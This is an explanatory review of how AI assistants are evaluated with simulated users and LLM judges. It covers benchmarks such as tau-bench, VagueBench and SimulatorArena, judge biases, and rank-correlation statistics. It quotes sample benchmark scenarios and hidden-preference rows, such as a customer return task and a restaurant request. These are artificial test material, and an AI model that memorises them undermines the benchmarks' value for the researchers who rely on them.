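# Simulated Users and LLM Judges: Evaluating AI Assistants with Feedback and Preferences Revealed over Several Turns

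## Two ways to use a language model in place of a human evaluator

An AI assistant is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, set up to answer a user's requests. The most direct way for developers to learn how well an assistant serves its users is to have people talk to it and rate it, but this takes time and money. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, about maths problems and about documents such as emails and blog posts. The conversations took more than 20 minutes each, and collecting them cost around 10,000 dollars.

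Many evaluations therefore use a second language model in place of the person. In LLM-as-a-judge, that model scores or ranks finished answers without taking part in the conversation. In user simulation, it plays the user by making a request, reacting to the answer, and revealing more of its assigned preferences as the conversation goes on. In *SimulatorArena*, a simulated conversation cost 2 to 17 cents, compared with 5 to 7 dollars for a human one.

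### One essay, tested both ways

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a personal essay about the year they moved back in with their parents. They want it to be under 600 words, dry in tone, and without a lesson at the end, but they don't say so. The assistant writes a warm, fluent 900-word essay that ends with what the year taught the user.

A judge receives the request and the draft, usually with a rubric (written scoring criteria). It might well give the draft 8 out of 10, since the essay is on topic and competently structured, and the judge hasn't been told that the user doesn't want a lesson. A tester could add the user's preferences to the rubric, which would lower the score, but the score still wouldn't show how the assistant responds when the user objects.

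To run the case with a simulated user, the tester gives the three preferences to a second model but hides them from the assistant, so they are called hidden preferences. The simulated user reads the draft and replies that the ending sounds like a greeting card. Three assistants whose first drafts might have received the same score from the judge can respond to this feedback differently. One cuts the last paragraph, another replaces the lesson with a new one, and the third asks what tone the user had in mind.

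*From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) includes a prompt that follows almost this script. The assistant must produce a complete draft right after the first message, and each later user message hints at one to three further preferences. But a single model writes both sides of the dialogue and has access to the preferences throughout, so the prompt produces a sample conversation and does not test an independent assistant.

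Scoring each answer separately can also favour the wrong behaviour. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give the example of an assistant that drafts a good introduction and later good conclusions, which together make an incoherent article. Asking about tone would have looked less helpful at that turn but led to a better article. They trained a model on estimates of how the rest of the conversation would go, which they made by having simulated users continue it. In a study with 201 crowd workers who wrote documents with an assistant, this model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The study compared training methods, not evaluation methods, but it indicates that real users notice qualities that single-answer scores miss.

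### The evaluation loop

Most simulated-user evaluations share the same steps:

1. The tester writes a scenario for the simulated user, with a task, some background and the hidden preferences.
2. The simulated user sends an opening request.
3. The assistant answers.
4. The simulated user checks the answer against its scenario and forms a reaction. Some designs have it write out its reasoning privately first.
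5. It sends its next message, which may reveal a preference if the disclosure rule (the rule for when it may do so) allows. The assistant answers again, and the exchange repeats.
6. A stopping rule ends the conversation.
7. A judge, the simulated user or a program produces the final score.

Dou and colleagues write the loop as three functions. At turn $t$, the simulated user $\pi_u$ writes a message based on its private information $I_u$, its writing style $S_u$ and the conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$. The assistant $\pi_a$ replies using that message, the same history and its own information $I_a$. After the last turn $T$, a rater $\pi_r$ scores either the whole transcript $H_T$ or something extracted from it, such as the finished document. $I_u$ and $I_a$ must differ, because an assistant that had everything in $I_u$ from the start could complete the task without a conversation.

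There are therefore three roles: user, assistant and judge. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) fills them separately, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, and seven models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, each tested as the assistant. The simulated user always sends the first message, and the conversation ends when it assesses the task as complete or after a maximum of 20 turns (30 for tasks that span several domains). The judge then scores the transcript on, among other things, whether the assistant completed the task and how far it adapted to this particular user. An assistant could do well on the first measure and much less well on the second. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, completed 96% of the single-domain tasks but averaged only 2.20 out of 4 for personalization.

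The loop doesn't require three different models. Dou and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o as both simulated user and rater in their main experiments. The stopping rule also varies. One simulator in *UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025), a toolkit for testing recommendation systems, has a separate prompt used only to decide whether to continue. The stopping rule affects the score, because a simulated user that gives up after one poor draft gives the assistant no chance to recover.

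### From agendas to language models

User simulation is much older than LLMs. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in search engine research to the 1960s. That field has mostly relied on fixed test collections, which consist of a set of queries and a list of the documents that count as relevant to each. Such a list works poorly for a system that composes a new answer every time.

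*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical model of preferences that does not involve conversation. The model gives each item a strength and uses these strengths to calculate the probability that a person prefers one item to another. Developers still use it when they train assistants on human comparisons.

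Dialogue researchers of the 2000s built simulators that could hold limited conversations by working through an agenda. In Bernard and Balog's description, such a simulator has a goal made up of constraints and requests. For a user who is looking for the song *Happy*, the constraints are that the genre is pop and the artist is Pharrell Williams, and the request is for the release year. The program turns each constraint into something to disclose and each request into something to ask, and puts them on the agenda. When the system under test asks about genre, one component converts the question into a code, a second selects the matching item from the agenda, and a third turns that item into a sentence such as "I like pop music, what do you recommend?" The tester can see exactly which preference the simulator discloses and when. But the wording is stiff, the components traditionally needed annotated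 training data, and an agenda of this kind can't produce feedback such as that an essay's ending is sentimental. An LLM can replace all three components with one prompt, but the tester has much less control over what it says.

In 2023 researchers began to use LLMs for both jobs. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, popularised LLM judges as substitutes for human preferences. Its follow-up questions were written in advance, so the second user message doesn't depend on the assistant's first answer. MINT, another benchmark from that year, let a simulated user respond to the assistant, and a series of interactive benchmarks followed. By 2025 the search community was running its first three shared tasks, or open research competitions, with simulated users. A simulated user can alter the conversation being evaluated, which a judge that only reads transcripts cannot do. In the shared task on debating,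 Gohsen and colleagues found that the simulated user opened in a grandiose style and most of the competing systems continued in it, which made the debates harder for human assessors to follow.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the later evidence about simulated users comes from one family of customer-service benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in a fictional shop and 50 in a fictional airline. Each setting has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the assistant must follow. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the assistant cannot see, and ends the conversation by sending a stop signal.

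In one instruction, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also includes the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

No judge reads the conversation. A program compares the final database with the one correct final state and searches the assistant's messages for the required facts, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

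$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

A success score that a program computes this way is called a verifiable reward. It requires tasks with only one acceptable outcome, so Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran trials and rewrote each instruction until they found no ambiguity. The check can still pass a flawed conversation. For example, an assistant that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but receives full marks.

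The benchmark also measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of a task. The simulated customer words its messages differently on every run. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate for one task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Three successes in four runs give 0.75 for $k=1$ but only 0.5 for $k=2$. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

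In these two domains the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has a simulated phone, with tools for actions such as switching airplane mode on or off. The assistant has to talk the user through the repair, and a program then checks the result, such as whether the phone has service. The 114 tasks are a sample from 2,285 combinations of smaller faults. When the assistant operated every tool itself, with no user involved, the success rate was 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, so a good part of the difficulty lay in the conversation.

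Barres and colleagues also had annotators look for mistakes by the simulated user, with GPT-4.1 playing both sides:

| Domain | Conversations with a simulated-user error | Conversations with an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

They attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone, whose state limits what the simulated user can plausibly do or report. GPT-4.1 failed about 26% of retail tasks, so if 12% of retail conversations contained a fatal user error, the simulated user may have caused nearly half of those failures. A database check can't be used to distinguish the user's mistakes from the model's. The 12% comes from six conversations out of fifty, so the true share could be quite different.

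GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks in 2025, but Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* now lists a top score of 99.1%, which leaves little room to separate the best models. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the benchmarks, announced a third version, *τ³-Bench*, which adds a banking domain with 698 documents to search and a set of spoken conversations. It also corrects older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Some of these had the wrong expected actions, so the benchmark itself caused part of the earlier error.

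### Ranking assistants and predicting one person

To find out whether a judge or a simulated user can replace people, researchers usually compare two rankings of the same assistants, one from people and one from the model. Two statistics are standard. Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with τ-bench, looks at every pair of assistants and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

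$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Spearman's ρ looks at how far each assistant has moved. With $d$ for the difference between an assistant's two ranks and $n$ assistants,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Say people rank four assistants A, B, C, D, which makes six pairs:

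| Model's ranking | Reversed pairs | Sum of $d^2$ | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| B, A, D, C | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B, D | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | 20 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

The third and fourth rankings each reverse two pairs, so they have the same τ. Spearman's ρ is lower when C jumps from third place to first, because it squares the differences in rank, which makes one large move count for more than several small ones. These formulas assume no ties; the variant τ_b adjusts for them. With few assistants, both coefficients change in large steps. Here, a single swap between neighbours changes τ by 1/3.

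A model's rankings of assistants can correlate highly with human rankings even if the model predicts individual verdicts poorly. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for two measures. System-level correlation averages each assistant's scores over all test items and then correlates the averages. Sample-level correlation correlates the assistants' scores on each item separately and then averages the results. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also computes correlations within each query before averaging them. System-level correlations are usually higher because averaging the scores first lets random disagreements cancel.

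In maths tutoring, the best simulated user that Dou and colleagues tested had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.88 across nine assistants but only 0.36 across single conversations. In document writing, the task closest to the essay, the correlation with a full user profile was 0.33 across conversations and only 0.37 across assistants. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, was 0.93 for the same nine assistants. The two measures probably differ because people rated seven of the assistants almost alike and two clearly lower. The simulated user identified the two weaker assistants but ordered the rest more or less arbitrarily.

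Averaging also doesn't remove an error that always points the same way. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges decide 4,000 comparisons that users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing anonymous models, had already voted on. They measured agreement on single verdicts with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and found a median of 0.22. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a κ of only 0.30 but still ranked the nine systems much as the voters did, with two of 36 pairs reversed (τ = 0.89). GPT-6 Luna, with a κ of 0.05, reversed 15 pairs (τ = 0.17). Han and Kim had predicted that the median τ would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

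Part of the gap between the two levels comes from disagreement among people. When two participants in *SimulatorArena* worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time, and 41.9% of the pairs differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. A model can match the average of such ratings better than most individuals do. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge's scores correlated more closely with the group average than those of 29 out of 36 human raters. But the average reader of the essay may well enjoy a closing lesson, and a judge that matches the average reader would then approve the paragraph this user wants removed.

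## How a language model judges answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic comparison of LLM judges' verdicts with human ones, though researchers had used LLM judges before. Later evaluations use the judging formats it described and its rule of showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

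In a typical run, every assistant answers the same requests. A program then fills in a prompt template with an instruction, a request and one or more answers, and sometimes adds a rubric or a correct answer. The judge returns a verdict, usually after a short explanation, and the program extracts the verdict and combines it with the other verdicts.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used an instruction that asks the judge to compare two answers on six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore their order, their length and the assistants' names. The verdict doesn't have to be text. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, read off the probability $P(r)$ that the judge assigned to each score $r$ from 1 to 5 and calculated the average:

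$$\text{score} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \, P(r)$$

A judge that gives the essay a 3 with probability 0.3, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.1 would score it 3.8. Averaging the scores by probability separates answers that would all receive a 4 if the judge had to write a single digit.

A correct answer in the prompt helps a judge a great deal, though some tasks, such as writing a personal essay, have no correct answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, given the default prompt, accepted a wrong solution to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of these problems itself. When they told it to work out the answer before grading, it failed in 6 trials, often because it copied the mistake from the solution it was grading. When they had it solve the problem in a separate prompt and then showed it that solution, it failed in 3. One of the judges in *JudgeBench*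 (2024), a test of judges, also writes its own reference answer before comparing the two candidate answers.

In the simplest format, the judge scores each answer on its own. This takes only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the tester changes the judge model. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes small differences easier to see, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Nine assistants form 36 pairs per request, and 30 form 435. Arena-Hard, which *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes, avoids this growth by comparing every assistant's answer with one fixed baseline answer, on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. A judge can also rank several answers in one prompt. A ranking of four answers implies six pairwise verdicts, but the judge has to consider all four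 at once.

With a checklist, the judge answers a narrow question about each requirement. For the essay, it could check whether the draft has fewer than 600 words, keeps a dry tone and ends without a lesson. The tester can see which requirements the draft missed, but must decide how much each one counts.

### From verdicts to a league table

The usual summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons an assistant wins. Ties often count as half a win. Win rates are fair only if all assistants face similar opponents. Suppose A wins 12 of 20 comparisons with B, B wins 64 of 80 with C, and A never meets C. B has the highest win rate even though it lost to A, because most of its comparisons were with C, a weak opponent.

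The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. With $s_i$ for the strength of assistant $i$, it assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A program then finds the strengths under which the observed verdicts are most probable. Here it can match both results exactly. A beat B 12 to 8, so A's strength is 1.5 times B's, and B beat C 64 to 16, so B's is four times C's. Only the ratios matter, so C's strength can be set to 1:

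| Assistant | Wins | Win rate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 60% | 6 |
| B | 72 of 100 | 72% | 4 |
| C | 16 of 80 | 20% | 1 |

The model ranks A first and predicts that it would beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons. With more assistants and more pairs, the strengths usually can't match every result, so the program searches for the ones that fit the results best overall.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. A would lead B by about 70 points. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed Elo ratings based on 42,000 human votes next to the models' average MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4 assigned.

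A single strength per assistant can't represent users who want different things. If half of readers like an essay to end with a lesson and half don't, two assistants that each please one half get equal strengths, even though each group prefers one of them. Small differences in strength are also unreliable. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), the order of individual system configurations depended on how the comparisons were run, and only the broader tiers stayed the same.

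### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, most of them graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time. These often-quoted figures exclude ties, which removes more than a third of the votes. When ties were included, and GPT-4's verdict was counted as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with one another 63% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people more often when the gap between two assistants was larger, from about 70% of the time when they were close in quality to nearly always when one was much better.

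The MT-Bench figures have hardly moved since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the same kind of labels in March and April 2026 and found agreement of 79% to 85%, but a Cohen's κ of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to the correction for chance, which κ makes by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

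$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With three possible verdicts and $p_e$ at one third, however, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78. The more likely explanation is that the percentages leave out ties and κ includes them. The 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included corresponds to a κ of 0.49, close to that of the best judges of 2026.

The judges differed much more on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. Their κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on this benchmark, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked fifth on MT-Bench, ranked 20th. A judge's performance on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge another kind.

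Four other evaluations from 2026 checked their judges on narrower decisions. In *AMA-Bench*, the judge had the correct answer and decided whether the assistant's answer matched it. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge decided whether an answer violated a given rule. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, the judge rated how strongly an answer endorsed a limitation on human rights, from 1 to 5. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge sorted the assistant's replies to a disagreeing user into four classes, by what happened to the assistant's original claim.

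| Evaluation | Type of verdict | Judge and people | People among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AMA-Bench* | Correct or not | 92.7% | not reported |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Yes or no | 86.7% (κ 0.71) | 88.9% (κ 0.76) |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Score from 1 to 5 | 80% and 62% for two raters | 56% |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Four classes | κ 0.52 | κ 0.54 |

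In the three cases with a human comparison, the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. People also did poorly where the judge did poorly in absolute terms.

Which people a judge is compared with also matters, because the same judge can look fairly good against one group and useless against another. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge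 did. The two groups had also worked under different procedures (the experts saw one another's scores before a second round), so the cause of the split is unknown.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can replace one of a panel of three human annotators. The test replaces one of the three human labels on each item with the model's label, then recalculates the panel's agreement using a coefficient on the same scale as κ. The model passes if the panel's disagreement reliably rises by no more than a tenth. For example, a panel with an agreement of 0.60 has a disagreement of 0.40, so its agreement may fall to 0.56. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed, or 95 when each model used its best prompt.

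Human agreement was below 0.2 on most datasets about preferences between AI outputs. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so a pass on such data means little. People may not agree on a verdict that the judge could match.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Testers measure it by presenting the same pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and counting how often the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5. As a judge, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude-v1.

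Swapping the answers can affect newer judges far less. Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the verdicts that change when a judge gets the same prompt again. After this correction, swapping changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts for five judges from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two older ones. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts of four judges that had to pick a winner. The two studies tested different models, and the task probably matters too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, and a judge that can't declare a tie has to choose even then.

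The same judge's position bias can also vary with the material. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned only slightly towards one position on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the model gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second.

Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal a judge's position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B reproduced its verdicts almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.99) but favoured one position 69% of the time.

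The standard remedy, from Zheng and colleagues, is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This keeps position from deciding a comparison, but it doubles the number of judgments and discards information. With the judge that reversed 53% of its verdicts, fewer than half of the pairs would produce a winner. In large evaluations, testers can instead assign positions at random. The bias then roughly cancels in the average, although individual verdicts remain unreliable.

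Another option is to estimate the bias. *DIAL* (2026) discusses versions of the Bradley–Terry model that include the display order. With $\beta$ for the advantage of coming first, the probability that $i$ wins when it comes first becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln s_i - \ln s_j + \beta)}}$$

If two assistants are equally strong and $\beta = 0.7$, the first answer would win 67% of the time. A program can estimate $\beta$ from pairs judged in both orders, then leave it out when comparing the assistants' strengths. This removes the average preference for one position, so it works less well if the bias varies from pair to pair.

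None of these methods affects a bias tied to the answer itself rather than its position. A judge that favors long answers, or that overrates its own model's writing (self-preference), will choose the same answer in both orders and so appear consistent.

### Length bias and other cues

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list to each answer, without new information. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

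For Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, the difference in length between two answers had practically no correlation with the verdict. The judges could still be biased, because cases where padding helps an answer and cases where it hurts can cancel out. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges now penalize padding. When they padded the better of two answers, the judges too often switched to the worse one. The older benchmark they built on pads only the worse answer, so it would make this bias look like good judgement.

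Length control is a statistical correction in which the tester estimates how much of the variation in scores or verdicts is associated with length and removes it. When Narayanan applied one to the summaries, the share of variation in the judge's scores that lay between the 16 systems fell from 39.5% to 36.9%, so length explained little of the difference between them. However, the correction treats padding and useful detail alike, and it can remove a difference that users care about. For example, the user who wants an essay under 600 words has a good reason to mark down one of 900.

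The newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study reacted to an emotional tone and to invented citations about as much as the older ones did. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since the emotional rewrites may also have been less clear, and a reader might well distrust an implausible reference.

Judging by separate criteria hardly changed the average bias in the closest test of whether a checklist of specific requirements would help. Lukassen and colleagues studied eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They asked the models either for one overall choice or for a separate choice on each of the six criteria, and then averaged the separate choices. The bias fell from 11.8 to 7.7 wrongly changed verdicts per 100 for one model and rose from 11.7 to 15.1 for another. But criteria such as helpfulness are still broad. A question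 with a checkable answer, such as whether the essay has fewer than 600 words, leaves less room for tone or padding to affect the verdict.

A rubric also lists its score options or criteria in a particular order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a test in which each option, or each criterion, appears equally often in every position. For a five-point scale, the tester averages ten judgements per answer.

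### Conversations with fixed user messages

Each of the 80 MT-Bench questions has two turns. In one question, the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then writes, "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." A judge comparing two assistants must therefore read two questions and four answers. When Zheng and colleagues split the turns between two prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the assistant's earlier answer. Showing both complete conversations in one prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question, greatly reduced this problem. GPT-4 then agreed with people as often on the second turn as on the first.

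A second turn that asks the assistant to revise its first answer tests whether it can work with its own earlier text, which a single answer can't show. The scores for the two turns aren't independent. An assistant that writes a poor first draft then has to revise it, so one failure can lower both scores.

Every assistant receives the same messages, so differences in score can't come from the user revealing more to one assistant than to another. The follow-up therefore has to make sense after any first answer. A request to rewrite the text would work, but a complaint about the lesson in the last paragraph would be confusing if the draft had no lesson there.

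Scripted user messages especially disadvantage an assistant that asks a question. If it asks what tone the essay should have and the next message is a request to shorten the text, it must continue with neither an answer nor a text to shorten. A judge could give it credit for asking, but can't tell from the transcript whether an answer would have led to a better essay.

### Predicting one person's verdict

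The judges described so far apply a general standard. A tester can also give a model information about one person and ask how that person would judge. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose the first, the second or neither. Each task had 21 annotators, who made 100 judgements each. For each annotator, the researchers gave the models up to eight examples drawn from 40 of these judgements and tested their predictions on the other 60. A model first predicted whether the person had a preference and, if so, which answer they preferred.

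Some prompts also included a record of the person's clicks and reading times, or the explanation they gave afterwards while watching a replay of their own session. Averaged over four models, and over different numbers of examples where there were any, the predictions were correct this often:

| Information about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
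| Past judgements and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgements and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The set-up that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgements and their explanations, was right 58.1% and 55.8% of the time, 9.9 and 5.8 points more than the same model without personal data. Examples from the right person also worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 and 4.4 points on average, so the models did use some information specific to that person.

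The method did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the person's own most frequent verdict. Annotators disagreed with the majority in a little over a fifth of cases, and in those the method predicted the annotator's verdict correctly only 36% to 37% of the time, barely above random guessing. These are the cases where a personal judge would be useful. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Collecting the explanations also took about five times as long per item as collecting the interface records.

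*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2026) tests how well six models predict students' ratings of AI-written feedback. The ratings came from 321 first-year high-school students in Japan, who had answered biology questions and received feedback on their answers. They rated the feedback on a three-point scale for each of six criteria, such as ease of understanding. The feedback was of six types, such as encouraging or especially comprehensive, giving 36 combinations of type and criterion. The models predicted the average rating for each combination and, in a separate analysis, the ratings of individual students.

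When the models had no information about the students, GPT-5's average scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the students' averages, and the smallest model's had a correlation of 0.06. The researchers then added personality profiles from the students' questionnaires. This moved every model's scores closer to the students' on average, but it didn't reliably improve how the models ranked the combinations. Gemini 3.5 Flash's correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.71, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

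For individual ratings, many correlations were only around 0.1 when the models had no examples of a student's ratings. Six examples from the same student raised the correlation in every case, up to 0.48 for Gemini 3.5 Flash with a personality profile. The same examples often made the larger models worse at ordering the group averages, so a prompt that helps predict one student's ratings may not be the best one for a whole class.

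The models also rated comprehensive feedback higher than the students did. Furuhashi and colleagues examined 92 cases in which at least two models, without personal data, had rated feedback more than a point too high. Of these cases, 34 involved comprehensive feedback. Some of the models' justifications for their ratings included the claim that the feedback matched the teacher's explanation, although the prompt contained no such explanation.

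## Hidden preferences and the rules for revealing them

Before a conversation starts, the tester has to write the simulated user's hidden preferences and a rule for disclosing them. The rule affects the result as much as the preferences do, because it determines what the assistant can find out and how.

### Writing the preferences

One way to create hidden preferences is to delete parts of a complete request. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark VagueBench this way in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, starting with about 100,000 requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. They kept 4,930 that spelled out what the user wanted. Language models then split each request into intents (what the user wants done) and details (how they want it done), with an average of 1.4 intents and 4.6 details per request.

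For example, the complete request might be to summarise an article in five bullet points with a focus on economics. In the intent-vague version, the user asks the assistant to "work on" the article but still mentions the five points and the focus. In the fully vague version, the user writes only "Help me work on this article." Intent-vague requests keep 77% of the original information on average, and fully vague ones keep 19%. The complete request is on record, so the tester knows exactly what is missing.

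A tester can also work backwards from a correct answer. For the shopping tasks in *ACCORD* (2026), a program picks a product from a simulated shop with over a million items and lists features, options and a budget that match the product. A language model then invents a situation in which someone would want it. The shopping tasks have about five preferences each, and the benchmark's travel tasks have about eleven.

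In most designs, the simulated user's prompt contains the preferences as text. One VagueBench prompt describes a user who wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 per person and ideally with a private room. The user's opening message is only "Palo Alto Japanese food". Each hidden preference has a row with its value, the words that count as asking about it, and a reply. The budget row, for example, lists the words "budget", "price" and "spending" and the reply "around $120 per person".

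The user who wants a personal essay would have three rows, one each for length, tone and ending. The ending row would be a problem because few assistants would ask whether the essay should end with a lesson.

### Answering only what the assistant asks

VagueBench's simulated user follows five rules:

1. A question that matches a hidden preference in meaning releases it. If the assistant asks which area the user would like to dine in, the user names University Avenue.
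2. A question that matches nothing gets a random deflection, such as "I haven't decided yet" or "you decide for me".
3. The user never volunteers a preference. "Any requirements for your meal?" matches only the occasion, so the user mentions the business dinner and nothing else.
4. The user releases each preference only once. If the assistant asks again, the user repeats the answer or says "I mentioned that earlier", and the assistant gets no further credit.
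5. A question that matches several preferences releases all of them in one reply.

The conversation ends when the assistant gives its answer, when it has found everything, or after ten turns. Of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, none asked a question in more than 11% of cases. GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the fully vague requests and 1.6% of the intent-vague ones.

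When Qwen3.5-27B was instructed to ask more questions, it asked them on 47% of fully vague requests, up from 2%, but also on 43% of requests that had nothing missing. After training on VagueBench conversations, it asked questions on 91% of fully vague requests and only 5% of complete ones. The training used the same disclosure rules as the test, so the model may partly have learned what this simulated user responds to. On ambiguous questions from another dataset, it asked only 16% of the time, up from 1%.

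The low rates don't necessarily mean the models were wrong to answer. Two annotators judged at least 96% of the vague requests to call for a question, but they saw the complete request next to the vague one. Someone who can see the missing budget is likely to think the assistant should have asked for it. The rules also treat a first draft as a final answer, so the user who wants an essay would never get to object to the lesson at the end.

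### The same assistant under two rules

The Palo Alto user has five things to reveal: that they want a restaurant recommendation, the area, the occasion, the budget and the private room. Suppose an assistant asks two broad questions, first whether the user wants a restaurant recommendation and then whether they have any requirements for the meal. Under VagueBench's strict rule, the user answers the first question by revealing that they want a recommendation, and the second by revealing the occasion. The assistant then wrongly assumes that the user wants to spend $40 and recommends a restaurant on that basis.

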